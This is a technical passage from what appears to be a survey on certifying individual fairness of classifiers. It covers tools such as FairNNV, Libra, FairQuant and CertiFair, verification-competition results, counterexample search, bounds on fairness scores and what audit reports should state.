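The German Credit result under the combined relation is much weaker than it looks from the 95.5% alone. The network's balanced accuracy is 49.8%, no better than chance, and its accuracy of 70.0% is below the 71.0% a model would get by giving every borrower the same answer. On Adult under noise, balanced accuracy fell only from 74.5% to 70.9%, so that network still distinguishes the two classes.

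A model without the sensitive columns always passes the category test, so the results in the category column are less impressive than they look. On Law School, fairness training certified only 51.1% of students, which is worse than leaving out race and sex. Ruoss and colleagues attribute the low rates on this dataset to their small γ of 0.1, compared with 1 or 10 on the others. But in their tests on Communities and Crime, values above 10 pushed the model towards predicting the majority label for everyone. They advise the producer to raise γ until accuracy on validation data drops below what the application requires.

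A consumer can also use the representation for tasks the producer did not train it for. On Health, the producer left out the labels for groups of medical conditions and added a loss that rewards the encoder for preserving the original features. Classifiers for the five most common groups then had certified rates between 86.1% and 98.4%. The classifier with the highest rate was again the least useful. Its accuracy was 72.4%, while predicting that no patient has the condition would be 72.5% accurate.

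### Star sets and FairNNV

Exact analysis is also possible without a mixed-integer solver. Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *FairNNV*, extended a general verification tool called NNV to fairness. The tool describes sets of inputs as star sets, which Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, a paper on the tool's latest version, define as

{ c + Σ αᵢvᵢ : Pα ≤ q }.

The vector c is the centre, the vectors vᵢ are directions, and the inequalities Pα ≤ q limit the coefficients α. If the only limits are −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1, the star is a zonotope. Additional inequalities can cut off parts of it. An affine layer transforms c and the directions and leaves the inequalities unchanged.

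When a ReLU's input z could be positive or negative, the exact method splits the star in two by adding z ≥ 0 to one copy and z ≤ 0 to the other. ReLU is linear on each half, so the analysis loses no precision. For the 42-year-old man, the split falls at x = 0.5. Above it, the score is −0.05, and below it the score is x − 0.55, between −0.15 and −0.05. The score is negative on both halves, so the method certifies him.

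Each split can double the number of stars, so a network with N neurons may need up to 2ᴺ of them. The tool also has an approximate mode that keeps a single star and over-approximates each ReLU. On 40 queries about aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each, Tumlin and colleagues report that the exact mode proved 17 properties and reached the 900-second time limit on another 17. The approximate mode proved 19 and averaged less than a second per query. Interval bounds in a commercial library proved none. An exact method can therefore certify fewer cases than an approximate one when time is limited.

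FairNNV switches a person's sex and checks whether the label stays the same. It calls this counterfactual fairness, although the check uses no causal model. The check matches the category relation used here. For its individual fairness check, FairNNV switches sex and also lets the numerical features vary by up to ε. The table gives the certified rates reported in 2026 for 100 people from the Adult dataset. The small network has hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons, and the medium one has one hidden layer of 50.

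| Network | Sex only | ε = 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 89% | 87% | 84% | 81% | 69% | 50% | 22% |
| Medium | 87% | 86% | 84% | 82% | 71% | 50% | 27% |

The first column compares two vectors, which requires no abstraction, so the missing 11 and 13 people are actual violations. The relation in the other columns is narrower than the combined relation of Ruoss and colleagues. According to Tumlin and colleagues, numerical noise applies only after the switch, so FairNNV compares a woman with slightly different men but not with slightly different women. Take the earlier lender whose score is n + 0.25c, where c is 1 for men. A woman with n = 0.2 gets the loan, and so does every man within 0.3 of her, because the lowest score among them is 0.15. But a woman with n = −0.1 is refused. The first woman would therefore pass this check but fail one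 that used the combined relation.

The published running times per person differ by a factor of about 100. In 2024, Tumlin and colleagues reported a total of 0.617 seconds for switching the sex of 100 people on their smallest Adult network. The 2026 paper gives 0.78 seconds per person for what appears to be the same network, on a newer computer, so either "total" or "per person" is probably a mislabel. The longest time in the 2026 paper, 98.7 seconds for the medium network at ε = 0.10, may be mislabeled too.

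Tumlin and colleagues also tested adversarial debiasing, which trains a second network to predict a person's sex from the classifier's output and penalises the classifier when it succeeds. Group fairness measures improved on all three Adult networks and accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points, but the certified rates for individual fairness mostly fell. Tumlin and colleagues suspect that debiasing works on the recorded data but fails in the regions between recorded people. Another possibility is that group and individual fairness conflict. A network that reads the sex column can narrow the gap between groups by treating a man and a woman with otherwise identical records differently, which counts as unfair under FairNNV.

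### General verifiers in 2025 and 2026

An analyst can check one person with a general verifier instead of a dedicated fairness tool. The verifier takes a description of a counterexample and returns either an input that matches it or a proof that none exists. For the combined relation, the description lists one box of numerical features for each combination of categories, and requires another label to score at least as high as the person's own. The standard input format, VNN-LIB, allows such alternatives. Version 2.0, released in 2026, also supports queries that run the same network on two inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes these queries as a way to check fairness without fixing a person.

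An annual competition compares these tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that 8 teams took part, with 16 benchmarks in the main track. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 benchmarks, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track queries, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The largest network had 138 million parameters, though some queries on it let only one pixel vary.

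None of the benchmarks uses a fairness dataset. The closest match is safeNLP, a set of 1,080 queries about sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and two labels. For each query, a tool has 20 seconds to determine whether a network gives one label to every input in a box. The networks that FairNNV checked had between 11 and 202 neurons, so typical tabular classifiers are well within the size range of current tools. The difficulty depends more on the number of ReLUs whose input sign is unknown, which grows with the threshold.

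SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the competition, gives a rough idea of how much linear bounds can prove without splitting. It searches for a counterexample, then tries one proof with optimised linear bounds. It proved 544 properties, about a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN, which also splits undecided cases. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary tabular queries, because the organisers of several image benchmarks removed the cases that simple linear bounds could prove.

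The verifiers themselves contain errors. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 58 for nnenum. They found none for Vibecheck, which came second and was built largely with the AI coding tool Claude Code. These counts may miss false proofs, because the correct answer to most queries is unknown and a false proof is discovered only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Rounding adds uncertainty near the decision boundary. The organisers run each counterexample through a reference version of the network. If it misses the required output by no more than 0.0001, they don't penalise the tool, but they also don't accept the counterexample as a refutation of another tool's proof.

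## Resolving undecided cases and reporting the result

A certification attempt for one person can end in three ways. The verifier certifies her if it proves that everyone in her similar set gets the same label as she does. A counterexample, meaning an actual input in that set with a different label, disproves fairness for her. If there is neither a proof nor a counterexample, the case is undecided.

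An undecided case may well be fair, because the analysis may have been too coarse or too slow to prove it. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) compared *FairQuant*, their tool for certifying fairness over the whole input space, with an earlier tool, Fairify. On one German Credit network with 124 hidden neurons, Fairify certified nothing in 30 minutes, while FairQuant certified 99.8% of the possible inputs in 1.24 seconds. Anyone who counted uncertified inputs as unfair would have rejected this network based on Fairify's result.

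Published tables often combine violations with undecided cases. Ruoss and colleagues report only certified rates, such as 28.9% for Law School under the combined relation. The model could be fair or unfair to most of the other 71.1% of students.

### Searching for a counterexample

Pal and colleagues search for counterexamples with the affine form that the verifier SAVer has already computed. Its coefficients show roughly how each feature moves the score. The search has five steps:

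1. Analyse the similar set and read the sign of each feature's coefficient.
2. If the person's score is negative, set every feature with a positive coefficient to its highest value and every feature with a negative one to its lowest. If her score is positive, do the reverse. This gives the most promising corner of the box.
3. Run the real model on this corner. If the label differs from hers, the corner is a counterexample and the search ends.
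4. Otherwise, cut the set in half at the midpoint of the feature with the largest coefficient, ignoring signs.
5. Repeat the procedure on both halves until a counterexample turns up or the search reaches a set limit.

The paper's example is the machine with the score 2x₁² + 2(2 + √2)x₂ + 1, whose decision boundary is a parabola. The input (0.5, −0.5) scores −1.91. With a threshold of 0.5, x₁ ranges from 0 to 1 and x₂ from −1 to 0. The coefficients are 1 for x₁ and 2 + √2 for x₂ (the paper prints 0.5 and 1 + √2, which have the same signs). Because both are positive and the input's score is negative, the search sets both features to their highest values. The resulting corner, (1, 0), scores 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, which flips the label and refutes fairness at (0.5, −0.5).

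The search is harder when all corners have scores with the same sign. If x₁ ranges from −1 to 1 and x₂ from −1/(2 + √2) to 0, every corner has a positive score, but the point (0, −1/(2 + √2)) scores −1. Pal and colleagues first cut x₂ in half, which doesn't help. They then cut the lower half at x₁ = 0, which turns this point into a corner.

Their own rule would not make that second cut. The coefficient of x₁ is still 0 in the lower half, so the rule would keep cutting x₂. Every corner would still have x₁ = −1 or 1, where the score is at least 1, so the search would never find the counterexample. One fix is to set features with a zero coefficient to their midpoint, which finds the counterexample on the first try. Another is to use the rule that Kim and colleagues apply to networks. They bound each feature's slope over the whole piece, multiply it by the feature's width, and cut the feature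 with the largest product. Here the slope of x₁ runs from −4 to 4 and its width is 2, so its product is 8, compared with 2 for x₂, and the rule cuts x₁ first.

One-hot columns also need care, because exactly one column per feature must be 1. Pal and colleagues choose the most influential one, which should mean the permitted category that pushes the score furthest towards the other label. With weights of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3, the third category has the largest absolute weight but is the wrong choice for raising a negative score.

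The table shows the three outcomes as percentages of the test set, converted from their published bounds for the combined relation. They obtained those bounds by testing one corner per person, without any cuts.

| Dataset | Kernel | Certified | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | linear | 91.6 | 8.4 | 0 |
| Adult | radial | 92.2 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Adult | polynomial | 0.03 | 10.5 | 89.5 |
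| COMPAS | linear | 94.9 | 5.1 | 0 |
| COMPAS | radial | 89.3 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| COMPAS | polynomial | 0.09 | 28.6 | 71.3 |
| German Credit | linear | 81.5 | 18.5 | 0 |
| German Credit | radial | 0 | 16.0 | 84.0 |
| German Credit | polynomial | 10.0 | 24.0 | 66.0 |

A linear score reaches its extremes at corners of the region, and the signs of the coefficients show which corner to check, so no linear case stays undecided. For the other kernels, Pal and colleagues also tried cutting the region into smaller pieces. They found few additional counterexamples when they cut down to 1/32 of the original size, but substantially more at about 1/1,000. Some of the undecided people are therefore treated unfairly, and a quick search that finds no counterexample is weak evidence of fairness.

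### Splitting the similar set to find a proof

Cutting can also produce certificates, because the whole similar set is certified if the pieces cover it and the analysis returns the person's own label for each piece. For example, with the radial machine that uses only age, plain boxes bounded the 48-year-old's score in [−0.05, 0.54] over ages 45 to 51, which left her undecided. After one cut at 48, the bounds are [0.12, 0.48] for the younger half and [0.07, 0.30] for the older half. Both ranges are positive, so she is certified without affine forms.

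Cutting the box works because the smaller boxes exclude some of the impossible combinations that widened the first range. Each cut can help more with affine forms, because their error for the square of a feature is proportional to the square of the feature's range, so halving the range divides the error by four. But if the lowest score in the set is very close to zero, settling the case may take very many cuts.

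The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of features. Halving each of the seven numerical features in German Credit once gives 128 pieces, and halving each of them twice gives 16,384. For the radial machine on Adult, one analysis takes about 0.48 seconds. Ten rounds of halving would need up to 2,046 further analyses per person, which would take about 16 minutes. Doing this for the roughly 480 undecided people would take up to five and a half days.

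It therefore makes sense to try fast methods first and use slower ones only on the cases still undecided. The general verifier NNV did this in the 2025 verification competition, according to Kaulen and colleagues. It first sampled inputs to look for a counterexample, then tried increasingly precise approximations, and finally used exact analysis where possible. The same approach would have saved Ruoss and colleagues time on their large Adult network. Running the exact solver only on the 8.6% of people whom the fast convex method left uncertified would take about 11 hours at its average speed, instead of five and a half days for everyone, although these cases are probably slower than most.

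### Lower and upper bounds on the fairness score

Suppose the bank tests 1,000 applicants and certifies 820, refutes 90 and leaves 90 undecided. At least 820 of them are treated fairly, and at most 1,000 − 90 = 910. In general,

certified / |T| ≤ fairness score ≤ 1 − refuted / |T|,

where |T| is the number of people tested. The bank's score therefore lies between 82% and 91%. Quoting the midpoint of 86.5% would be a guess, because nothing implies that half of the undecided applicants are treated fairly. More computing time can raise the lower bound or reduce the upper one.

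These bounds are certain for the 1,000 applicants tested but only estimates for anyone else. If the applicants are a random sample, the standard 95% margins are about 2.4 percentage points for the certified share and 1.8 for the refuted share, so the score for the whole population plausibly lies between about 80% and 93%. Smaller test sets give weaker estimates. Even if a verifier certified all 200 test borrowers in German Credit, then at 95% confidence, up to 1.5% of the population could still be treated unfairly.

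The estimate also assumes that future applicants resemble past ones. If the bank starts advertising to students, it will need a new test set. For actual decisions, the bank can run the verifier on each new applicant instead of relying on the estimate, which often takes less than a second per applicant.

A single score also doesn't show whether the failures are concentrated in one group. If all 90 refuted applicants were among the 150 people over 60, the model would be fair to at most 40% of that group, but the overall bounds would still be 82% and 91%.

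### Errors that can spoil a result

A nearly constant classifier gets a high fairness score for the wrong reason, like the constant answer that is 75.4% accurate on Adult. Balanced accuracy exposes this:

½ · (true positives / all actual positives + true negatives / all actual negatives).

For example, the German Credit network that Ruoss and colleagues certified for 95.5% of borrowers had an accuracy of 70.0% and a balanced accuracy of 49.8%. The test set contains 142 good and 58 bad risks, so these figures are only possible if the network classified 139 of the good risks and 1 of the bad risks correctly. It therefore classified 196 of the 200 borrowers as good risks, which would have been obvious if the results had listed how many people received each label.

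Preprocessing can differ between the proof and the deployed system. Suppose the bank verified its three-leaf decision tree with a mean age of 35 and a standard deviation of 10, but the live system uses newer values of 38 and 12. The certificate for the 41-year-old applicant covers an otherwise identical 38-year-old. In the live system, the 41-year-old's age is standardized to 0.25 and she gets the loan, but the 38-year-old's is standardized to 0, which leads to the leaf for refusal. The proof is correct, but it applies to a different function of age. The analyst can catch this by sending the original rows through the live system and comparing the resulting vectors with those in the proof.

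These tests provide no evidence about people with missing values, because the published pipelines drop incomplete records. In Adult, this removes 3,620 of the 48,842 people. A live system still has to handle applicants who leave a field blank.

If the analysis lets one-hot columns vary freely, an apparent counterexample may not describe a possible person. The analyst should decode every counterexample into an ordinary row and check that each categorical feature has exactly one valid category and every other feature has a value that can occur.

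Rounding can make a certificate false. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented inputs for which two verifiers gave unsound results. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, distinguishes rounding in the verifier from rounding in the network. Most verifiers ignore the second and assume the network computes with exact real numbers. For ordinarily trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at extremely small thresholds and none at the standard ones, but tampering with a network's weights can make the problem much worse. Rounding also depends on the hardware and software. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Recording the lowest possible score behind each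 certificate helps identify doubtful cases. A lower bound of 0.2 usually leaves ample room for rounding, but one of 0.0000001 may not.

Unreported timeouts make a model look less fair than it is. They are probably why the Communities and Crime forest scored lower under noise than under a wider relation. Running times that cluster around one value are another sign of unreported timeouts.

Averages over several models can also mislead. Ranzato and colleagues trained their fairness-aware trees 1,000 times and reported medians, which for German Credit are 72.0% accuracy and 52.54% balanced accuracy. No single tree can have both on this test set, because at 72.0% accuracy the nearest possible balanced accuracies are 52.2% and 52.7%. Medians are sensible for describing a training method, but a bank that deploys one tree needs the results for that tree.

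### What a report must state

Counterexamples are much easier to check than certificates. Anyone with the model can run it on both people and compare the labels, whereas checking a certificate usually means repeating the analysis, preferably with a different tool. The 2025 competition therefore settled disagreements by requiring any tool that claimed a violation to supply a valid counterexample. The organisers recomputed the network's output because some recorded outputs were missing or wrong. A correct answer scored 10 points, no answer scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −150.

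For another person to check a fairness result, the report needs to state:

- which model file the analyst tested, with a checksum and the numerical precision used in deployment;
- the complete preprocessing, including means, standard deviations, column order and the treatment of missing values;
- the similarity relation as a formula, with the features that may vary, the thresholds in real units, and whether noise and category changes may occur together;
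- the abstract domain or solver, the tool's exact version and settings, the hardware and the time limit (Kaulen and colleagues list the code version and hardware for most tools);
- where the test set comes from, how many people it contains and which records the analyst removed;
- the numbers of certified, refuted and undecided people, overall and by group, and how many undecided cases hit the time limit;
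- accuracy and balanced accuracy, the accuracy of a constant answer, and how many people receive each label;
- the outcome and running time for each person, as in the competition tables of Ladner and colleagues, with the lowest score bound for each certificate where the tool computes one;
- every counterexample as a readable row, with the label that the deployed model gives it.

Pal and colleagues put their implementation, datasets and scripts in a public archive with a permanent identifier, so others can rerun the experiments. A bank often can't publish its customers' records, but it can give an auditor access to the same kinds of files.

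## Certifying the whole input space

The proofs in the preceding sections all start from a given person. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues object in *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* that this is a weak form of fairness, because proofs for a test set don't cover anyone outside it. This is most worrying for minorities, for whom representative test data can be hard to collect. John and colleagues object that, by definition, the pair that makes a model biased need not appear in any dataset.

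### What a test set can miss

Calzavara and colleagues measured the gap on random forests. Their analysis returns a set of boxes containing every input whose label might change if sex changed. They then counted how many test-set rows and how many of 100,000 randomly generated rows fall inside those boxes. The table gives the results for forests of 13 trees with a maximum depth of 6.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Test rows at risk | Random rows at risk |
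|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.0% | 0.6% | 23.5% |
| German Credit | 73.0% | 37.5% | 48.6% |
| Health | 81.0% | 2.0% | 25.9% |

The Adult forest looks almost perfectly fair on the test rows, but it may treat nearly a quarter of the random rows unfairly.

However, a generator that fills in each feature at random can produce unrealistic people, such as a 17-year-old widow with a doctorate, so the 23.5% is not an estimate for any population. A bank can also cover everyone it decides about by checking each new applicant with a local verifier. The objection is stronger when nobody will run a verifier later, for example when a regulator has to approve a model before its release.

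### Two copies of one model

Showing that a classifier violates individual fairness takes two runs. For example, refusing a 45-year-old man a loan is unfair only if a similar woman gets one. Computer scientists call this kind of requirement a hyperproperty. Most verifiers check one run at a time, but placing two copies of the model side by side creates a larger model that processes both inputs in a single run.

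Khedr and Shoukry build such a product network in their framework CertiFair. Its input is the pair (x, x′). Each weight matrix W becomes a matrix twice as wide and twice as high, with W in the upper left and lower right corners and zeros elsewhere, so the copies don't influence each other. A final layer computes |C(x) − C(x′)|, with the labels coded 0 and 1. ReLUs can do this, because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). An ordinary verifier then searches for a pair that satisfies

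|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ δᵢ for every i, and |C(x) − C(x′)| > 0.

If no such pair exists, the original network is globally fair. The two-copy network has twice as many ReLUs as the original, which squares the worst case for an exact method that may have to try 2ᴺ combinations of active and inactive neurons. With version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB format, released in 2026, an analyst can run the two-copy query on any verifier that supports that version, without building the two-copy network by hand.

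The bank's small network computes the score ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.3 − 0.25m. If both copies receive the same age x, the ReLU terms cancel in the comparison, and the woman's score is always 0.25 above the man's. Women get the loan when x exceeds 0.3, or just over 38 years, and men never do. The comparison therefore covers all ages at once, showing that the network is fair for everyone aged 38 or younger and unfair for everyone older.

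### Libra: working backwards from the decision

*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) takes a different approach. Its tool, Libra, computes which inputs lead to each label, drops the sensitive feature, and looks for overlaps. Suppose a network refuses people over 60 who ask for more than 10,000 and approves everyone else. Without the condition on age, the refusals cover all amounts above 10,000 and the approvals cover all amounts. They overlap above 10,000, so the decision depends on age there. For amounts up to 10,000 there is no overlap, so the network is fair.

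To find these regions exactly, an analysis must trace each label back through the network and consider two cases, active or inactive, for every ReLU. A network with just 20 hidden neurons has more than a million such paths, so Libra starts with a fast forward pass that rules out most of them.

The paper's example is a credit network with four hidden neurons and two inputs, amount and age, both scaled from 0 to 1. The analyst allows at most two neurons of unknown state per piece of the input space and sets the minimum width of a piece to 0.25.

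1. Over the whole space, the forward pass can't determine the state of any neuron. Libra splits the space by amount but never by age, so every piece still contains people of all ages and Libra can check it separately.
2. For amounts from 0 to 0.5, three neurons are always active. One is unknown, which is within the budget.
3. For amounts from 0.5 to 1, all four are unknown, so Libra splits again. From 0.5 to 0.75, two are unknown, which is acceptable. The piece from 0.75 to 1 is over budget and already has the minimum width, so Libra sets it aside.
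4. The two accepted pieces have two always-active neurons in common. Libra groups them and runs one backward pass for both, with 4 paths instead of 16.
5. The backward pass describes the inputs for "approve" and "refuse" by linear inequalities. Libra then drops age and intersects the two regions within each piece.

The network is fair for amounts up to 0.54 and biased from 0.54 to 0.75, a range that covers 21% of the input space. At an amount of 0.75, for instance, it approves people with a scaled age below 0.51 and refuses the rest. The analysis gives no result for amounts above 0.75 unless the analyst allows a larger budget.

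Splitting by amount alone cannot fix the state of every neuron. One neuron in the example receives −0.31 · amount + 0.99 · age − 0.63, which is negative for the youngest people and positive for the oldest, whatever the amount. Libra skips the backward pass for a piece only if the forward pass finds a single label for all of it.

Urban and colleagues tested how far the method scales on networks trained on Adult, using a 12-core computer and a 13-hour limit. The table compares the whole input space with the subset of white, single, blue-collar private-sector workers aged up to 53. "Covered" inputs are those that Libra classified as either fair or biased.

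| Hidden neurons | Whole space covered | Time | Narrow group covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.9% | 1 h 29 min | 100% | 3 min |
| 80 | 61.4% | 10 h 25 min | 99.96% | 3 min |
| 320 | 24.3% | 9 h 42 min | 99.95% | 4 min |
| 1,280 | no result | over 13 h | 99.95% | 25 min |

They conclude that the size of the analysed space matters more than the size of the network. But on the two largest networks, no piece reached the backward pass, so every certificate comes from a region where the network gives everyone the same label, which is the easiest kind of fairness to prove.

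A more precise forward pass can save time overall. On a Japanese credit dataset, with no minimum width and a budget of four unknown neurons, Libra took 6 hours and 13 minutes with boxes but 17 minutes with symbolic linear bounds. The tighter bounds cut the number of pieces that needed a backward analysis from 15,446 to 425.

Libra also detected bias that Urban and colleagues had planted. They made German Credit fair with respect to age by adding a copy of each person for every other age value, with the same label. In a second version, they gave bad credit scores to some people aged 60 and over who asked for more than 1,000 euros. They trained eight networks on each version. For loans above 1,000 euros, the median biased share of the input space was 6.7% for networks trained on the fair data and 23.4% for those trained on the biased data. Training on the fair data therefore didn't guarantee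 a fair model, even though that data contained no two people who differed only in age but had different labels.

### FairQuant: a certified percentage

FairQuant, a tool by Kim and colleagues, drops the backward pass over regions. It analyses each piece of the input space twice with symbolic linear bounds, once for each value of the sensitive attribute. If both ranges of scores are positive, or both negative, everyone in the piece is treated fairly. If one is positive and the other negative, everyone is treated unfairly. Otherwise, FairQuant halves the piece and repeats the analysis on each half.

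Their example network scores job applicants by interview score s (1 to 5), years of experience e (0 to 5) and sex m (1 for men):

h₁ = ReLU(2s + 0.5m + 1.2e), h₂ = ReLU(−0.2s + 0.7m + 0.4e), score = 0.2h₁ − h₂.

A positive score means a positive decision. There are 30 pairs of a woman and an otherwise identical man. Over the whole input space, women's scores lie in [−0.2, 2.64] and men's in [−0.8, 2.37]. Both ranges include zero, so no pair can be certified yet. FairQuant then separates interview scores of 4 and 5 from the rest. For those interview scores, the ranges are [1.49, 2.65] for women and [1.0, 2.36] for men. Both are entirely positive, which certifies 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40%. The next split certifies the 6 pairs with an interview score of 3, raising the total to 60%. Checking the remaining 12 pairs by hand shows that 6 are fair and 6 are unfair, so at most 80% of the pairs can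 be certified.

The search stops after 20 halvings. From the 15th onwards, FairQuant also samples up to ten inputs in each piece and gives up on any piece where it finds a counterexample. The certified percentage is therefore a lower bound on the share of the input space that is fair.

Kim and colleagues compared FairQuant with Fairify, which divides the input space into a fixed number of boxes in advance. Fairify uses a solver for logical formulas to check each box for a counterexample, and it can't certify any part of a box that contains one. On one German Credit network with 9 hidden neurons, 194 of the 201 boxes contained a counterexample, so Fairify certified only 3% of the space. FairQuant certified 58% in 7 seconds.

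The table gives the range of results over 32 networks. Bank is a dataset about whether customers respond to a marketing campaign. The sensitive attribute is age (in two groups) for Bank and German Credit, sex for Adult, and race (white or not) for COMPAS. Both tools had 30 minutes per network.

| Dataset | Networks | Hidden neurons | Certified by Fairify | Certified by FairQuant | FairQuant's time |
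|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 8 | 18–300 | 1.0–77.3% | 83.7–96.4% | 0.4–71 s |
| German Credit | 5 | 9–124 | 0–99.0% | 32.7–99.8% | 0.3–32 s |
| Adult | 12 | 10–200 | 0–0.6% | 19.1–91.1% | 0.9 s–8 min |
| COMPAS | 7 | 24–10,000 | 0–80.0% | 97.3–98.2% | 0.01–101 s |

The COMPAS row is weaker evidence that the method scales than it appears, because the problem is tiny. For each network, the unfair percentage equals the number of counterexamples divided by 624 (17 counterexamples give 2.72%, and 11 give 1.76%), so the input space seems to contain only 624 pairs. Running the network on all 1,248 inputs would then settle every case. The Adult results, where the certified share averages 59%, are better evidence of what FairQuant can do.

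FairQuant can also leave most of a fair model's input space undecided. It certifies a piece only if everyone in it gets the same label, so any piece that crosses the decision boundary stays undecided, even if the network ignores the sensitive attribute. For example, a model that adds up ten features ranging from 0 to 1, subtracts 5, and never uses sex is fair. Twenty halvings cut each feature's range into quarters, but about 88% of the resulting pieces still cross the boundary. Libra's backward pass avoids this problem because the regions for the two labels don't overlap when the sensitive attribute has no effect.

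### Allowing small numerical differences

Libra, Fairify, FairQuant and the forest analysis let only sensitive attributes change, so they avoid the problem of chains of similar people. The problem returns when the similarity relation also tolerates small numerical differences, and the methods handle it differently.

CertiFair divides the input space by combinations of categories, which confines each chain of similar individuals to one combination but doesn't break it. It reports the share of combinations without a counterexample. For an ordinary German Credit network this was 8.64%, which matches 7 of 81 combinations. As Athavale and colleagues point out, a fully certified network can then change its answer only when a category changes. Khedr and Shoukry trained a network on Adult that was 100% certified with numerical differences allowed and 82.3% accurate, compared with 84.6% for the ordinary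 network. If the verifier treats the numerical features as continuous, this network's answer cannot depend on them. To rule out trivial solutions, they report the share of people who receive the positive label (17.4%, compared with 20.8% before). This shows that the network doesn't give everybody the same answer, but it could still give the same answer to everybody within each combination of categories.

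They also compared local with global certification on Adult. With a tolerance of 0.03, they certified 100% of the individual cases but only 66% of the combinations. This gap overstates how much the local check missed, because one counterexample anywhere fails a whole combination. At the tighter tolerance of 0.02, the local rate was lower, at 89.25%. Tightening the tolerance cannot lower the rate for a single network if every case is resolved, so the rows either describe different networks or include unresolved cases.

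One solution is to let the outputs of similar people differ by up to a tolerance δ. John and colleagues treat x and x′ as unknowns and minimise f(x) − f(x′) over all similar pairs. If the minimum is at least −δ, the model meets the tolerance everywhere. For a linear score, the largest difference is the same wherever the pair lies, so the global bound is as easy to compute as the local one. For polynomial models, the problem is NP-hard from degree two, so John and colleagues use relaxations. Any proof obtained this way is valid, but some fair models may go unproved.

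In *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, Benussi, Patane and colleagues extend this to neural networks with a mixed-integer program. The model no longer has to give everyone in a chain of similar people the same answer, because the probability may change by up to δ at each step, or 10δ over ten steps. But the certificate doesn't guarantee that similar people end up on the same side of a cutoff.

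The program must also model the final sigmoid, the function that turns a score into a probability. A local check for equal labels can skip it, but here the size of the change in probability matters. Raising a score from 0 to 1 moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, whereas raising it from 4 to 5 moves the probability only from 0.982 to 0.993. Benussi and colleagues bound the curve with straight segments, and more segments give a tighter bound. If the solver reaches its time limit (180 seconds in the main experiments), its current upper bound on the change is still a valid certificate.

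The networks had one to four hidden layers with 8 to 64 neurons each and did not receive the sensitive columns. Even so, for people 0.25 apart, the bound on the change in probability exceeded 0.5 for every network, enough to allow opposite decisions. The bound may be this high partly because the method is imprecise. For a Mahalanobis distance, the program replaces the ellipsoid of similar pairs with a box around it, and with n features the corners of that box are √n times too far apart. With 25 features, the bound may come from a pair five times as different as the analyst meant to allow. The final formula in the paper also limits this box by ε² where the derivation gives ε. For ε = 0.2, an implementation of the printed formula would leave out similar pairs and could produce false certificates.

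Under the confidence condition of Athavale and colleagues, a 22-year-old and a 62-year-old can get different labels if, at every label change along the chain between them, the network's confidence (the probability of its chosen label) is at or below a threshold on both sides. To check this, they pass two copies of the network to Marabou, a general verifier, and approximate the confidence with 35 line segments.

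Their networks had up to 50 neurons. They proved a German Credit network fair with respect to sex in 10 seconds and to age in 11, both at a threshold of 0.5. For ethnicity on COMPAS, they found counterexamples at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99 and proved fairness only at 0.999, which took almost three hours.

With two labels, a threshold of 0.5 exempts almost nobody, because the chosen label always has a probability of at least 0.5, so chains apply nearly in full. Athavale and colleagues report that their Adult network keeps its label under small changes to numerical features at any confidence above 0.5, which suggests that it barely uses those features. Its 77% accuracy is consistent with this, because always giving the same answer would be almost as accurate.

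High thresholds raise a different problem, because confidence depends on the scale of the network's scores. Halving all the scores changes no decision, but it lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.81. A network with counterexamples at a threshold of 0.9 might therefore pass after this rescaling. An analyst who uses this definition should report how many people receive decisions with confidence above the threshold.

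### From regions to people

A global analysis can return thousands of boxes, which few people could interpret. Calzavara and colleagues turn them into readable rules, such as a guarantee that customers who earn more than $4,000 a month get the same answer whatever their sex. Suppose a forest may discriminate only in two boxes:

- x₁ above 1 and up to 5, with x₂ above 3 and up to 8;
- x₁ above 4 and up to 7, with x₂ above 2 and up to 6.

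The algorithm begins with single conditions and keeps those that avoid both boxes: x₁ ≤ 1, x₁ > 7, x₂ ≤ 2 and x₂ > 8. It then combines the remaining conditions and finds, for example, that x₁ > 5 together with x₂ > 6 also avoids both. Each round adds one condition. If the algorithm stops early, it may miss some fair inputs, but the rules found so far remain valid.

In tests with up to six conditions per rule, ten rules covered around 90% of the test rows in Adult and Health, while German Credit needed twenty to reach 80%. Calzavara and colleagues chose the rules that cover the most people in the training data, so the rules focus on inputs that occur in practice.

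By default, Libra and FairQuant treat all inputs as equally likely, so their percentages don't measure the share of people treated fairly. Both methods can instead weight each region by a probability distribution. The result is a distributional certificate, a bound on the share of a population that the model treats fairly. Suppose 3% of applicants to the credit network ask for amounts in the biased range from 0.54 to 0.75, and 1% ask for more. The network is then fair for at least 96% of applicants, although Libra certified only 54% of the input space. The proof for each region is still exact, but the 96% is only as reliable as the estimate of how much applicants ask for.

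## Training and repairing models so that they can be certified

When a model's certified rate is too low, the model has to change. Ruoss and colleagues trained an encoder to map similar people to nearby points. Other researchers have used the verifier during training, started from a fair network and tried to keep it fair, or altered the weights of a trained network. If the similarity relation only lets sensitive attributes change, deleting the sensitive columns is a much simpler alternative to all these methods.

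### Genetic search for fair trees

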